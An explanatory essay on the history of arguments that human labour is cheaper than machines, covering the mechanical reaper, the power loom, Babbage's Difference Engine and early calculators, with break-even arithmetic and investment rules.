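# The track record of cost-comparison arguments against automation investment

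## What does a cost comparison between a machine and a worker claim?

People deciding whether to buy a machine usually compare its cost with the wages of the workers who do the job now. They have often concluded that the workers are cheaper, and sometimes they were right. The argument has come up in weaving, office calculation, telephone switching, translation and factory work, and since 2024 in the debate over how fast businesses will adopt artificial intelligence (AI).

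The mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, is an early example. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) recounts that Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, but American farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. McCormick sold two in 1840 and 29 in 1843, and in 1859 the family firm sold more than 5,000. In the 1960s, the economist Paul David argued that most farms had been too small to spread the price of a reaper over enough acres to make it cheaper than hired hands. A student paper, *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, gives David's threshold for the start of the 1850s as 46 acres of wheat. On that account, a farmer with 25 acres who decided against a reaper in 1850 was right about his own costs, but he would have been wrong to predict that reapers would never catch on, since they were selling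 in large numbers within about five years.

### The decision claim and the forecast claim

Someone making a *cost-comparison argument* claims that nobody should buy a machine, or that it will not spread, because human labour does the same work more cheaply. The farmer refuses the machine because he believes that buying it now would lose him money, which is a *decision claim*. He tells his neighbours that the machine will remain uneconomic and so will spread slowly or not at all, which is a *forecast claim*.

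A decision claim covers one buyer, on one date, at that date's prices, so a price quotation and a wage book are nearly enough to establish it. A forecast claim also requires wages, the machine's price, its performance and the amount of work to be done to stay roughly the same, and other buyers to resemble this one. People who make the forecast seldom state these premises, which the decision claim does not support. The forecast can also be right when the decision claim is wrong. The owner of a very large farm might have been foolish to refuse a reaper in 1850 and still have predicted correctly that most of the county would do without one for some years.

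In the chapter on machinery that he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, David Ricardo wrote that machinery and labour compete constantly, and that machinery "can frequently not be employed until labour rises". On this view, a cost comparison that favours the worker holds only until wages rise enough to justify the machine. Ricardo also thought that America, where food was cheap, offered much less temptation to use machinery than England did. A generation later, railway building had pushed up wages in the Midwest, and farmers there were buying reapers by the thousand. His remark about America failed as a forecast, but a reader who applied his rule about wages would have known when to stop relying on it.

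### The break-even condition

Ricardo gave the simplest version of the comparison. A machine costs £5,000, lasts one year, and does the work of 100 men whose wages come to £5,000, so the manufacturer has no reason to prefer either. If the men's wages rise to £5,500, he buys the machine. Ricardo considered the objection that higher wages should also raise the price of the machine, since workers build it. He answered that building it takes fewer than 100 men (he supposed 85), because part of the £5,000 is the maker's profit. A rise in wages therefore increases the cost of hand labour more than the cost of the machine.

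Most machines last longer than a year and need somebody to run them, so the general condition has one more term. A machine pays when

K / Q + c < h

Here K is the machine's yearly capital cost, which is the value it loses through wear and age plus a return on the money invested in it. Q is the number of units it makes in a year, c is the running cost per unit, which covers power, repairs and the wages of whoever tends the machine, and h is the labour cost of making one unit by hand. The machine saves money if its yearly capital cost divided by its yearly output, plus its running cost per unit, is less than the labour cost per unit. The *break-even point* is the wage, machine price, speed or volume at which the two costs are equal. The break-even volume is K / (h − c). If c is equal to or greater than h, the machine saves nothing at any volume, even if it is free.

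A hypothetical workshop sticks labels on 80,000 jars a year. A worker earns $20 an hour and labels 100 jars in that time, so labour costs 20 cents a jar. A labelling machine has a yearly capital cost of $12,000, or 15 cents a jar. One operator, also paid $20 an hour, can label 400 jars an hour with it, which adds 5 cents a jar, and power and repairs add 1 cent. The machine therefore costs 21 cents a jar, one cent more than labelling by hand, so the workshop should keep its workers.

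| Change to the example | By hand (cents per jar) | By machine (cents per jar) | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 21 | – |
| Wage rises from $20 to $22 an hour | 22 | 21.5 | about $21.30 an hour |
| Volume rises from 80,000 to 100,000 jars | 20 | 18 | about 86,000 jars |
| Machine speed rises from 400 to 600 jars an hour | 20 | 19.3 | 500 jars an hour |

Any one of these changes makes the machine cheaper than hand labelling. A wage rise does so even though it also raises the operator's pay, because each extra dollar an hour adds one cent to the cost of a hand-labelled jar and only a quarter of a cent to the cost of a machine-labelled one. A 7 per cent rise in either the wage or the volume is enough to close the cost gap, so the workshop's owner has a sound reason not to buy this year but very little basis for predicting what the trade will look like in ten years.

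The same factors drove adoption of the reaper. David put most weight on wages, which rose relative to the price of reapers and so lowered the acreage a farmer needed to justify buying one. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (Pomfret 1976) extends David's model and, for Ontario between 1850 and 1870, ranks improvements in the machine's design first, then larger operations, then the relative prices of labour and machines. One such improvement was the self-raking reaper, which lowered c in the condition above because it needed one operator where the earlier type needed two.

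Pomfret's other departure from David matters more for forecasting. David had compared the threshold with the average farm, but Pomfret's earlier thesis, *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70* (1974), used the whole spread of farm sizes. If most farms grow between 20 and 40 acres of grain, a fall in the threshold from 80 acres to 60 adds almost no buyers, while a fall from 40 to 20 adds most of the farms in the county. Pomfret found such a critical region, in which changes in wages or farm size that had previously made no difference began to have large effects. This produces the familiar S-shaped curve of adoption, slow and then fast, so a long stretch of low sales is poor evidence that sales will stay low.

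### Why an incumbent and an entrant can both be right

So far the comparison has assumed that the buyer gives up only the old wage bill by switching. Many buyers also own equipment for the old method, and that changes the comparison. An *incumbent* is a firm already equipped for the old method, and an *entrant* is a new firm choosing its method from scratch. *Operating cost* is the cost of running equipment, excluding its purchase price. *Total cost* is operating cost plus the yearly cost of the capital invested.

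In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the economist W. E. G. Salter used the replacement rule to explain how whole industries change. A new firm has not bought any equipment yet, so it compares the total cost of each method. An existing firm cannot recover what it spent on its old equipment, so it should replace that equipment when the total cost of the new machine falls below the operating cost of the old method.

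Suppose the workshop grows to 100,000 jars a year and buys its labelling machine, at a total cost of 18 cents a jar, of which 6 cents is operating cost. Two years later a better model appears with a yearly capital cost of $9,000 and an operating cost of 3 cents a jar, or 12 cents a jar in all. A new firm is right to buy the better model because 12 cents is less than 18, but the workshop is also right to keep its old machine, which costs only 6 cents a jar to operate. The workshop should switch only when the new model's total cost drops below 6 cents a jar, or when wear pushes the old machine's operating cost above 12.

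Owners find this hard to accept when the old machine was expensive. *Replacement Analysis*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a machine bought for $50,000 five years ago and now worth $8,000. The $50,000 is irrelevant to the decision, but the $8,000 matters if the owner could sell the machine for that, because keeping it means going without the money. Preinreich (1940) discussed an earlier, simpler statement of the rule and listed shortages of new machines, capital and demand for the product among the things that can upset it.

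An incumbent's refusal to buy the machine is therefore weak evidence for a forecast claim. The refusal can be correct even while every new firm in the trade is choosing the machine, and the reason for it disappears as the old equipment wears out. The incumbent's cost comparison differs greatly from a new firm's when the manual work depends on expensive equipment, such as a telephone operator's switchboard, but only slightly when the worker uses cheap hand tools, because almost all of the cost is then wages.

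### Payback, discounting and the hurdle rate

The yearly capital cost K depends on the return the buyer demands. The labelling machine's $12,000 is roughly what a buyer must set aside each year to recover a price of $48,000 over five years and earn 8 per cent on the money. At 100,000 jars a year, the machine saves $14,000 a year in operating cost over hand work, which a firm can weigh against the price in several ways. The *payback period* is the time the savings take to cover the price, about 3.4 years in this case, and doesn't count anything that happens afterwards. *Discounting* values later money at less than present money, so at 8 per cent, $1.08 next year is worth $1 today. At that rate, five years of savings are worth about $55,900, which is more than the price. The *hurdle rate* is the minimum yearly return a firm demands from an investment. This machine returns about 14 per cent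 a year, so a firm with a hurdle rate of 12 per cent buys it and a firm with a rate of 15 per cent doesn't, even though both face the same wages and are considering the same machine.

Firms differ in which test they use. *The theory and practice of corporate finance*, a survey of 392 chief financial officers, found that large firms relied heavily on discounting, while small firms were relatively likely to use payback. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Presidential Address* (2022), finance chiefs also regard their own corporate plans as reliable only about two years ahead on average, which pushes them towards short projects and the payback test. A machine that takes 3.4 years to pay for itself is at a disadvantage in such a firm, even if its returns in the fourth and fifth years are high.

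Hurdle rates also tend to exceed the cost of capital. AFP's *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) reports that most organisations use their calculated cost of capital as the baseline, and that others add a buffer for risk. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, found a wider gap in what large companies tell analysts on conference calls. These companies used rates that averaged 3 percentage points above the cost of capital, and most changed them less than once in five years. In the United States the average gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, largely because the cost of capital fell and firms did not change their rates. These figures deserve more weight than AFP's, because firms that raised their rates went on to invest less. In the jar example, raising the required return from 8 to 11 per cent lifts the break-even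 volume from about 86,000 jars to about 93,000. A workshop labelling 90,000 jars would then report that the machine was too expensive, even though it would have earned more than the cost of capital. Critics of factory investment have counted overly high rates among the misuses of discounting.

### Four questions for a past verdict

Four questions help to establish what an old judgement against a machine was worth. The reaper shows why each of them needs asking.

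1. **What did the judge compare?** David's threshold sets the cost of a reaper against the cost of harvest labour on one farm's own grain. Other judges have compared a machine's full price with a single year's wages, or left out the operator.

2. **Were the sums right at the time?** Here the 25-acre farmer's case begins to look weaker. The economist Alan Olmstead objected that the relevant acreage was all the grain a reaper could cut, on any farm. As *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* reports, a quarter of the McCormick purchases he sampled from the 1850s were joint ones, and by 1852 some midwestern farmers were hiring a reaper at 50 to 75 cents an acre, which does away with the threshold altogether. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, later found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers. Pomfret examined rental and cooperation in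 Canada and found no evidence there that overturned the threshold model, so the answer may depend on the place. A midwestern farmer with willing neighbours may have been wrong to refuse even in 1850.

3. **What changed afterwards?** For the reaper, nearly everything did. Wages rose, farms grew, and the machine went from a crude and unreliable prototype to something well engineered. In Pennsylvania, Maryland and Virginia a McCormick reaper cost about $155 in the early 1850s and about $120 by 1855. Wheat prices jumped as well, when the Crimean War cut off Russian grain.

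4. **How long did the verdict last?** In the United States it lasted about twenty years from the first patents, and in Canada about ten years longer. Twenty years is ample for a farmer deciding about the next harvest, and much too short for a young man planning to live by cutting grain. Where the machine's cost is falling at a known rate, a forecaster can estimate in advance when it will cross the wage.

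## When did the power loom become cheaper than the hand loom?

In British cotton weaving, the power loom became cheaper than a well-paid hand weaver soon after 1800, and cheaper than a badly paid one about twenty years later. Tens of thousands of people still wove cotton by hand in the 1840s, because their pay had kept falling.

The first power looms would have been unprofitable at any wage. In 1784 Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who had never seen anyone weave, proposed a weaving mill to some Manchester gentlemen, one of whom feared that the new spinning mills would soon make more yarn than the available weavers could use. The gentlemen all agreed that the idea was impracticable, Cartwright recalled in a letter reprinted in Guest's *The Steam Loom*, an extract from an 1823 history of the trade. His first loom needed two strong men, who could work it only slowly and for short periods, and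 its running cost alone was higher than the cost of weaving by hand.

Cartwright improved the design and spent about £30,000 on it, according to the economic historian Robert Allen (2017) in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. His own mill at Doncaster failed, and a larger one that licensees built in Manchester burned down. Guest names one obstacle that had little to do with the loom's mechanism. The *warp*, the threads running the length of the cloth, had to be dressed with flour paste, which weavers on the early power looms applied a short stretch at a time as the warp unrolled. The loom had to be stopped each time, so every loom needed its own weaver.

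### The cost of one piece of cloth

William Horrocks of Stockport patented an improved power loom in 1802, the first to go into commercial use. To explain why it was profitable when earlier ones were not, Allen compares the cost of making a standard product, a piece of printer's cloth, by hand and by power. Most of his data come from a 1977 dissertation by John Lyons, who used firms' accounts and trade manuals to reconstruct the costs of a mill with 100 looms and a ten-horsepower steam engine. Lyons asked whether such a mill was worth building in each year from 1815 to 1852. Allen holds prices and wages at their average for 1800–17 and changes only the machinery.

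A piece of printer's cloth was 29 yards long and 28 inches wide. Weaving one took 87,696 *picks*, or passes of the shuttle carrying the *weft*, the crosswise thread. A good hand weaver made about 100 picks a minute while the shuttle was moving, but spent roughly a third of the day setting up and mending threads, so the average was 65. At that rate, a weaver made about 2.1 pieces in a 47.5-hour week.

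In 1800–17 a hand-woven piece sold for about 300 pence (there were 240 pence in a pound). Allen uses this price as the cost of hand weaving, since the weaver's pay was whatever remained after the yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income. Yarn accounted for 189 pence of this. A power mill had to buy the same yarn, so power weaving was cheaper only if its other costs came to less than the remaining 111 pence.

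Lyons's mill cost about £4,500 to build and equip. Allen charges 15 per cent of that a year for the use of the capital and 10 per cent for depreciation, or about £1,130 a year however much cloth the mill produces. In the model, power-loom weavers also earn a fixed weekly wage. A faster loom therefore spreads the capital cost and most of the labour cost over more pieces, so the cost per piece falls steeply as speed rises.

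Horrocks's loom averaged only 35 picks a minute. In the model, a piece woven at that speed cost 320 pence, 20 pence more than one woven by hand. In 1803 Thomas Johnson, also of Stockport, invented a machine that dressed the whole warp before it went on the loom. One weaver with an assistant could then run two looms, which halved the weaving labour in each piece. This lowered the break-even speed to about 33 picks, just under what Horrocks had achieved. Allen estimates that without the dressing machine, the loom would have needed seven more years of improvement. Johnson's invention is an early example of a *complementary change*, a further change in equipment, organisation, skills or customer habits that a machine needs before it pays.

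Allen also gives a cost of 341 pence at 30 picks, to show that a slightly worse loom would have lost a lot of money. That figure must be for a mill without a dressing machine. If a mill with a dressing machine broke even at 33 picks, its cost at 30 would be at most about 311 pence, even if every expense except yarn rose in proportion as the loom slowed.

A power loom running at about half the speed of a hand weaver could still compete, because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and the women who worked the looms earned less than hand weavers did. At 13 hours a day, six days a week, one of Horrocks's looms made about 1.9 pieces a week, so a weaver with two of them made 3.7.

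Allen takes the closeness of 33 and 35 as evidence for his model, but the evidence is fairly weak because both numbers are estimates and the gap between them is small. A very small gap is consistent with the slow sales, though. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and most of the few firms that used them had been founded by engineers trying out new designs. A manufacturer who kept using hand weavers in 1805 gave up very little, though the same may not be true of later manufacturers who refused ring spindles and automatic looms.

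### If weavers had stayed cheap

The 300 pence reflected an extraordinary period for weavers, when spinning machines had made yarn cheap and plentiful and weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, quotes William Radcliffe, Johnson's employer, who remembered families bringing home between 40 and 120 shillings a week. On Allen's figures, weavers earned 93 per cent more in 1793–1817 than they would have if their pay had kept its earlier relation to other wages, which was about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage around 1770.

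Allen reruns the comparison with weavers' pay at that 70 per cent. The price of a hand-woven piece drops from 300 pence to 245. After the cost of yarn, 56 pence remain instead of 111, so the break-even speed roughly doubles. A mill would have needed about 70 picks a minute with a dressing machine and more than 80 without one. The best looms had reached about 65 by 1820, and Richard Roberts's loom, patented in 1822, averaged 76. With cheaper weavers, the power loom would therefore have become worth buying about twenty years later than in the first comparison.

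Allen goes further and suggests that without the boom in weavers' pay the power loom might never have been invented, since nobody would have financed two more decades of work on a machine that lost money. This is harder to accept, because by his own account weavers earned about as much as labourers in the late 1780s, when Cartwright was spending his fortune on the loom. Inventors sometimes fund a machine that isn't profitable yet because they expect it to become so.

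He makes a similar argument about the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. He argues that high wages for women who spun at home made even a crude jenny profitable in eighteenth-century England, when it would not have been in most other countries. Critics have questioned both the wage evidence and the emphasis on wages. The textile historian John Styles argues that the leading accounts have ignored demand for particular cloths. Such demand could also affect the loom model, which treats hand-woven and power-woven cloth as the same product. Guest thought that power-woven cloth was visibly more even, though according to *The Industrial Revolution*, machinery improved quality much less in weaving than in spinning.

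### Falling pay kept the hand loom going

After 1820, looms became much faster and power weaving spread quickly. The table combines Allen's estimates of both, with each speed taken from the nearest date for which he gives one.

| Year | Average loom speed (picks a minute) | Power looms | Hand weavers | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 35 | hundreds | 184,000 | about 0% |
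| 1820 | 65 | 14,150 | 240,000 | 10% |
| 1835 | 100 | 108,894 | 188,000 | 71% |
| 1845 | 130 | 225,000 | 60,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 200 | 400,000 | 10,000 | 100% |

There were more hand weavers in both 1820 and 1835 than in 1806, although a commercially usable power loom had existed since at least 1806. By 1835, the power loom was far more productive than the hand loom. Guest reports that a 15-year-old with two steam looms could already weave seven pieces of shirting a week in 1823, while a very good hand weaver in his prime could weave two.

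Low wages kept the hand loom in use. A hand weaver owned little equipment and lived on what was left of the cloth's price, so his pay fell when cheaper cloth came on the market. According to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, a weaver in east Lancashire could earn up to 23 shillings a week at the start of the century but only 5 to 8 shillings by 1826. That April, weavers there spent four days breaking power looms. One weaver told a parliamentary inquiry that he had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797 and 5s. 6d. in 1834, when he was working two hours more a day. *Hand loom weavers*, in Hansard's record of parliamentary debates, reports that his weekly wage had once bought 281 pounds of flour and by then bought 81.

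The power loom can't have caused all of this. Pay was already falling after 1815, when power looms wove only about 5 per cent of cotton cloth, and 1826 was a year of severe depression. In their petitions, the weavers blamed bad masters as well as machinery. Some employers were alarmed too. When Bolton petitioned for an inquiry in March 1834, 45 manufacturers signed a petition of their own, according to Hansard.

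Whatever the cause, low pay made it harder for the power loom to compete. In Allen's counterfactual, cutting the weaver's pay roughly doubled the speed that a power loom needed to match the hand loom on cost. As wages fell through the 1820s and 1830s, the speed that loom-makers had to reach kept rising. J. C. Symons, who investigated the trade for the government, wrote in 1839 that many fabrics suited the power loom but were still woven by hand only because of "the exceedingly low rate of wages" (quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*). These included the blue and white stripes and checks made for export.

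A manufacturer of striped cloth could therefore show, correctly, that a power loom would save him nothing. But his calculation depended on weavers accepting wages they could barely live on. Some accepted them because they valued working at home and setting their own hours, and others had no choice. W. E. Hickson, another of the government's investigators, found in 1840 that young men were either earning better wages or leaving the trade, while many of the old could do nothing else. Any cost advantage that depended on such workers would last only while they stayed in the trade.

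### Was hand weaving still competitive in the 1830s?

Economic historians disagree about when power weaving became cheaper than hand weaving. In a 1978 book on steam power, G. N. von Tunzelmann compared the costs of weaving a cotton cambric by each method in the mid-1830s. He concluded that hand weaving could still compete then, and that the power loom became cheaper only in the 1840s, when high-pressure engines cut the cost of steam power. Lyons (1987), in *Powerloom profitability and steam power costs*, disputed this. Allen thinks Lyons's most telling objection was that von Tunzelmann had assigned each power-loom weaver one loom when the normal number was two. Von Tunzelmann (1995), in *Time-Saving Technical Change*, accepted that Lyons had refined the data but was still not convinced about the second loom.

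A rough calculation from Allen's figures shows why the number of looms per weaver matters. At 100 picks a minute, a power loom made about five pieces of printer's cloth a week. Its weaver earned 11 shillings (132 pence) a week, which is 26 pence a piece with one loom and 13 pence with two. A hand weaver who earned 6 shillings a week and made 2.1 pieces cost about 34 pence a piece. The mill therefore had only 8 pence a piece left to cover its engine, building, looms and overseers with one loom per weaver, compared with 21 pence with two.

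The contemporary evidence mostly favours Lyons. Guest describes boys and girls of 14 or 15 minding two looms each in 1823. By 1833, some weavers with a child to help them were minding four. But the German economist Schulze-Gaevernitz wrote later in the century that weavers in the 1830s had minded one loom, or at most two. The number probably varied with the mill and the cloth.

Allen suggests that the dispute hardly matters, because a power loom running at 100 picks would have been cheaper whether a weaver tended one or two. His own thresholds of 70 and 80 picks support this, but they assume a hand weaver earning 70 per cent of a labourer's wage. By the middle of the century building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers, and the gap was probably already wide by 1835. A power loom would have had to run faster than those thresholds to undercut a hand weaver earning 5s.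 6d. a week. Power looms were probably cheaper for most plain cotton by the mid-1830s, when they wove 71 per cent of all cotton cloth, but von Tunzelmann was probably right about some fabrics for some years after that.

### Ulster linen

Allen tests his argument about wages on linen weaving in the north of Ireland. A cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, chiefly a sturdier frame and a vibrating roller to ease the strain on a less elastic yarn. Yet in the 1840s, when hand weaving of cotton had nearly ended in Britain, Ulster still wove its linen by hand. Allen argues that the important difference was cheap labour, and that the province was too closely tied to Britain for ignorance, institutions or a shortage of equipment to explain the continued use of hand looms.

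He quotes William Charley, who wrote a book on the linen trade in 1862. Charley recalled that as long as a man would work a hand loom for a shilling a day, people in the trade felt that "no power-loom could work much, if at all cheaper". The Famine of the 1840s then reduced the number of workers through death and emigration. Wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to bring in power looms for the coarser cloths. This is close to Ricardo's rule that machinery is often not worth using until wages rise. The Ulster manufacturers seem to have been right not to buy power looms in 1840, but anyone who took their refusal as a forecast would have been wrong within about fifteen years.

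The evidence is less clear than Allen suggests. Looms were improving while Irish wages rose, so a better machine may account for part of the change. The average speed of a cotton loom went from about 130 picks in 1842 to 200 in 1860. A shilling a day, or about 6 shillings a week, is also slightly more than the Lancashire cotton weaver of 1834 said he was earning, yet the power loom was displacing cotton weavers there. Mill wages were probably lower in Ireland too, which would have made power weaving cheaper there. These comparisons suggest that linen was harder to weave by power than the short list of modifications implies. The historian K. James argued in 2004 that adoption in Ulster was slow even after it began, because the loom needed further technical adjustments before it paid in all circumstances.

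### What contemporaries expected

In 1823, when there were about 10,000 steam looms and well over 200,000 hand weavers, Guest predicted that the steam loom would "entirely supersede the hand Loom", at least in Britain. Four years later the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, called the change from hand to power gradual but certain.

Observers in 1840 had far more evidence, and some were less sure. They doubted that anyone could build a machine to weave fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed with fashion, such as Paisley shawls. Hickson visited a mill where 620 power looms ran in a single room, and was surprised when everyone he asked told him there were almost as many cotton hand looms as ever. He supposed the power loom had created a new market for its cloth and barely affected the old one. Allen's estimates suggest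 that what people told Hickson was already out of date, since the number of hand weavers had fallen by more than a fifth between 1820 and 1835. By 1845 it was down to about 60,000.

Guest had based his forecast on how fast the power loom was improving and on the hundreds of mechanics and manufacturers working on it. Hickson was counting the hand looms still in use, most of which remained because weavers had accepted lower and lower pay.

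## Why were calculating machines and compilers judged not worth their cost?

People who turned down a calculating machine usually compared its cost with that of the calculations people already did by hand. The British government was probably right by that test to abandon Charles Babbage's Difference Engine in 1842, and many offices were right to keep their clerks in the 1940s. The test failed as a forecast because people wanted far more calculation once it was cheap. A similar argument arose in the 1950s over *compilers*, programs that translate readable formulas into instructions a machine can run.

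### Tables made by addition

Early nineteenth-century astronomers and navigators relied on printed tables of logarithms and other functions, which clerks known as computers calculated by hand. In 1821 the mathematician Charles Babbage and his friend John Herschel were comparing two clerks' results for the same table. The results disagreed so often that Babbage wished aloud that steam had done the work, according to *The Little Engines that Could've* (Collier, 1970).

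Babbage designed the Difference Engine to make tables by the *method of differences*, which reduces the work to addition. One of his favourite examples was x² + x + 41. For x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 it gives 41, 43, 47 and 53. The differences between these values are 2, 4 and 6, and they always grow by 2, so the next difference is 6 + 2 = 8 and the next value is 53 + 8 = 61. The engine would hold each set of numbers on a column of wheels and add one column to the next as somebody turned a crank. A small model that Babbage finished in 1822 produced thirty values of this formula in two and a half minutes.

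The labour that Babbage's engine would replace was already cheap. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony organised the production of mathematical tables in France like a factory. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, about eight calculators worked out the starting values, and 60 to 80 people, most of whom knew only basic arithmetic, did the adding and subtracting. Collier and MacLachlan explain in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection* that Babbage thought a machine could do the work of this last group. The mathematicians and calculators would still have to be paid.

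In an open letter of 1822, Babbage wrote that the engine's output would probably not repay its cost "for a long period of time". By his account, the Chancellor of the Exchequer agreed. The Chancellor told him that the government did not normally fund inventions, because sales should reward the inventor, but that nobody could build this one for profit and its tables would be valuable at sea.

Six Fellows of the Royal Society sounded more optimistic in July 1823. In a letter transcribed in *Archives of the British Government Treasury Department* (2014), they told the Treasury that the engine could make tables at an expense that was "trifling" beside the cost of "mental labour", but they gave no figures. They probably meant the cost of operating a finished engine, whereas Babbage meant the total cost, so both could have been right. The Board of Longitude, which rewarded aids to navigation, had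 already considered giving him £500 but doubted that the engine would be useful enough. Its secretary, Thomas Young, nevertheless sat on the Royal Society committee that endorsed Babbage that spring.

The Treasury first gave Babbage £1,500 to build his calculating engine. According to his memoirs, he expected to finish in two or three years at a cost of £3,000 to £5,000. By the end of 1828 he had spent about £6,000. In 1831 the engineer Marc Brunel estimated that finishing the engine would cost another £8,000, and advised the government to allow for £12,000. Work stopped in March 1833, when Babbage refused to keep advancing money to his engineer, Joseph Clement, and Clement laid off his men. The engine had cost the government £17,000, according to Marshall's 1873 lecture, *Babbage's Calculating Machine*. The work had produced one working section, about a tenth of the whole engine, and thousands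 of loose parts.

### Airy's advice

In September 1842 the Chancellor asked George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, whether Babbage's engine was worth more money. The £17,000 already spent could not be recovered, so only the cost of finishing mattered. The Treasury estimated this at about £8,000, which Babbage thought was much too low. Airy replied that the engine was worthless, and the government abandoned it in November.

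Suppose the Treasury could earn 5 per cent a year on its money and hire a clerk for £100 a year. Invested at that rate, £8,000 would have paid four clerks indefinitely, and £17,000 would have paid eight. By this rough estimate, to justify finishing it, the engine had to replace more than four clerks' worth of routine addition every year and also cover the cost of repairs and an attendant.

Babbage had also weakened the case for finishing the Difference Engine. In 1834 he invented a more general machine, later called the Analytical Engine, and in 1836 he told the government that it completely superseded the old one. He added that a new difference engine built on the same principles would cost less than completing the first.

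Airy had called the engine "a humbug" in 1837, so he was not a neutral adviser. Still, the Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy* describes his opposition as reasoned and credible within the limits of practical table-making, mainly as practiced at the Greenwich Observatory. Nils Selander in Sweden and Urbain Le Verrier in France also rejected such engines for making tables.

The main public argument for the engine was that it would eliminate errors. The science lecturer Dionysius Lardner made this case in 1834, citing more than 3,700 acknowledged errors that he had counted in 40 volumes of tables. Swade's *Automatic Computation* calls this a poor argument because Lardner ignored the corrections that users had made to the standard tables over decades. Babbage's own work also weakened the argument. In the 1820s he had compared the existing tables of logarithms, recalculated the values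 on which they differed, and used a team of clerks to produce a corrected table, which publishers were still reprinting after 1900. A good table had to be made only once, so there might soon have been little left for the engine to calculate.

Airy's advice did not cover the engine's uses in mathematics, which interested Babbage more than errors did. For example, an operator could solve an equation by turning the crank until the result wheels all showed zero, then reading the solution from the number of turns. This made trial and error systematic, and it worked for equations that nobody could solve by algebra. Swade thinks Lardner's focus on errors damaged the engine's prospects by hiding such uses. But he also says Babbage's related ideas about new number series had no effect on the development of mathematics. Airy's assessment would have been more complete if he had considered these uses,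 but they might not have changed his advice.

### A cheaper engine finds two buyers

Lardner's article inspired a Swedish printer and journalist, Georg Scheutz, and his son Edvard to build a difference engine, which they finished in 1853 with about £560 from the Swedish state. It was delicate and slow, taking 30 seconds to calculate a number that Babbage's design would have produced in about four, by Collier's estimate. A Royal Society committee concluded that it would be useful mainly for recalculating old tables. Le Verrier advised the French government not to buy it. The Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, paid £1,000 for it and apparently never put it to significant use.

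The second buyer was Britain's General Register Office, which wanted to compute life tables from census returns and records of births and deaths. An engineering firm offered to build a copy for £1,200, and this time Airy supported the purchase, so he was not opposed to calculating engines in general. The machine he had been asked about in 1842 was unfinished and its cost was unknown, while this one had a fixed price and a specific job.

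The engine was ready in 1859, and the Office published its *English Life Table* in 1864, but less than a quarter of the tables were printed from plates the engine had made. Some of the engine's work seems to have duplicated hand calculations as a check. Collier reports no saving in money, and the Office does not appear to have used the engine again. By 1861 the Scheutzes had stopped trying to sell copies of it.

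In 1852 Babbage offered the government plans for a simpler engine, but Lord Derby's ministry turned them down because the cost was "utterly incapable of being calculated". Babbage complained that ministers were judging by the cost of the first engine, although machine tools had improved greatly since then. Finishing a square foot of cast iron by hand had cost about 12 shillings in 1826, and a planing machine of the 1850s did it for about a penny, 1/144 of the price. The first engine's cost was therefore an outdated guide to the second's, but there was little demand for such engines. The Scheutz engine cost a fourteenth of what the government had spent on Babbage's first and still found only two buyers.

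Babbage's supporters argued that the money spent on the engine had led to better tools. Lord Rosse, president of the Royal Society, said that these improvements had more than repaid the engine's cost, and two leading engineers agreed when Babbage asked them to. Collier finds this claim hard to assess. Clement did build most of his important tools while working for Babbage, and one of his workmen, Joseph Whitworth, later developed the standard screw threads that most of the world adopted. But nobody could have put a value on such benefits in 1823, and a cheaper project might have produced them too.

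### From clerks to electronic computers

When calculators began to sell in large numbers, most of the buyers were offices that needed to add up ledgers. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) reports that fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed in the 1870s. Makers produced about 6,700 in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s.

Nordhaus reproduces a test that the manufacturer Burroughs published in 1909. A clerk earning $8 a week took nine minutes to add a list of figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine. If the clerk did nothing but add, the machine saved five-sixths of the wage, or about $350 a year. If the clerk spent an eighth of the time adding, the machine saved about $43 a year. Burroughs sold the machines and had an incentive to choose a favourable task, but even on its figures a small shop could reasonably have decided not to buy one.

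Nordhaus also estimates the cost of calculation from the nineteenth century to 2006, using hand calculation as the baseline. His unit of speed is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. The costs in the table are for arithmetic that would take this person 278 hours. The last column is a rough calculation from his other figures and uses his assumption that each machine runs for 2,000 hours a year.

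| Period | Speed (hand = 1) | Cost in 2006 dollars | Cost in hours of wages | Yearly cost of one machine, in workers' yearly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 | 278 | – |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 | 53 | 1.2 |
| 1900–39 | 18 | 92 | 31 | 2 |
| 1940–49 | 1,670 | 26 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 1950–59 | 118,000 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 30 |
| 1960–69 | 2.9 million | 0.034 | 0.003 | 28 |
| 1970–79 | 75 million | 0.0006 | 0.00004 | 11 |

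Nordhaus's figures are for the median machine in each period, and he warns of large errors before 1945. His article gives the dollar cost for the 1950s as 76.4, but his growth rates and wage figures both imply 0.764, so the table here uses 0.764.

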